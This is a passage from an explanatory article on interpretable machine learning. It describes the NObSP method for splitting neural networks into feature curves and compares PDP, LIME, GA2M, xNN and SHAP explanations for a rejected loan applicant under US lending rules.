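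- A complex model used only during design. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* uses a foundation model to find promising pairs of features, then gives the pairs to an EBM. The EBM's plots pass, because the foundation model plays no part in the predictions.

NObSP, the 2026 method of Caicedo and colleagues, is a harder case. It splits a finished neural network into a curve for each feature and a remainder for the interactions. The last layer of the network only computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, and NObSP uses this fact in three steps:

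1. Run the network with only one feature active and the others set to a baseline, and record the numbers that reach the last layer.
2. Do the same with every feature active except that one.
3. Use the two sets of numbers to separate the part of the prediction that belongs to the feature from the part that the other features can account for. This step, called an oblique projection, reduces double counting when the network represents several features in overlapping ways.

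On an artificial problem with known curves, NObSP scored 0.989 for reproducing them and Kernel SHAP scored 0.966. Caicedo and colleagues argue that NObSP avoids the trade-off between flexibility and readability, because the network can learn anything before NObSP splits it.

The curves, constant and remainder add up to the network's prediction, but no one can read the remainder from a plot. For a network that had learned the running example, the curves should be close to x1, x2² and a flat line, up to constants, and the interaction 2·x1·x3 would be in the remainder. The curves alone therefore fail the test, because only the network can be used to compute the rest. NObSP shows how large the remainder is for each case, so the reader can tell when the curves are not enough.

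A display can pass the test and still be hard to read. A printout of every weight in a neural network would pass, and so would all 4,456 terms of the readmission model, but the list of six terms would fail. Passing also does not guarantee that the terms are unique or that they describe the world accurately.

### Reasons for rejected loan applicants

Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, who worked at the lender Discover, note that Regulation B of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give rejected applicants the reasons for the decision. According to *Towards algorithm auditing*, companies comply by providing a list of reasons, generally four at most, so applicants don't see the model itself.

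The four methods would fill in that list differently, as the running example shows. Suppose f is a credit score with an average of 1 and the lender rejects anyone who scores below 1. An applicant with x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = −1 scores 0. In the table, the LIME figures are slopes at the default width without binning, and the others are contributions relative to the average. The GA2M and xNN reproduce f exactly.

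| Method | Result for this applicant |
|---|---|
| PDP | x1: +1; x2: 0; x3: 0 |
| LIME | x1: 0.26; x2: 0.74; x3: 0.74 |
| GA2M | x1: +1; x2: 0; x1 and x3 together: −2 |
| xNN with four curves | x1: +1; x2: 0; x1 + x3: −1; x1 − x3: −1 |

The PDPs don't explain the rejection, because they add up to a score of 2, which the lender would accept. LIME gives x1 the wrong sign, as it did earlier at this width. Even with the correct slopes, LIME would show what might change the score but wouldn't explain why it was low.

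The GA2M shows that the cause is the combination of x1 and x3. The lender still has to put this into words, for example "income too low for the size of the loan". The xNN is equally exact, but it gives two reasons for one interaction, and few applicants would understand either.

SHAP would split the −2 equally between x1 and x3, leaving x1 at 0 and x3 at −1. The lender would then name only x3, and the applicant would not learn that the effect of x3 depends on x1. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues use the interventional version of SHAP because financial regulation concerns how the model itself uses its inputs.

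A lender can also use a post-hoc method to build a readable model. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, trained XGBoost on data from Lending Club and used SHAP to choose the ten most important features, 88.5% fewer than in the full data. They then trained an EBM and a logistic regression with added yes-or-no features from small trees. They report performance comparable to XGBoost's. The final models pass the test above, and ten features are few enough for an expert to check each curve.

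*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (2021) lists EBMs and explainable neural networks among the readable models suitable for lending. It also repeats Rudin's view that black boxes are probably no more accurate than readable models on the tabular data lenders use. The 2026 results for foundation models contradict that view.

Banks also follow guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from faulty or misused models. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* (2024) describes wide resistance to black boxes in finance and cites guidelines from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, as a formal expression of it. A brief description in a medical paper is weak evidence that the guidance forbids complex models. The accounts of US rules here date from 2024 or earlier, so a lender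 should check the current texts of Regulation B and the guidance before choosing a method.
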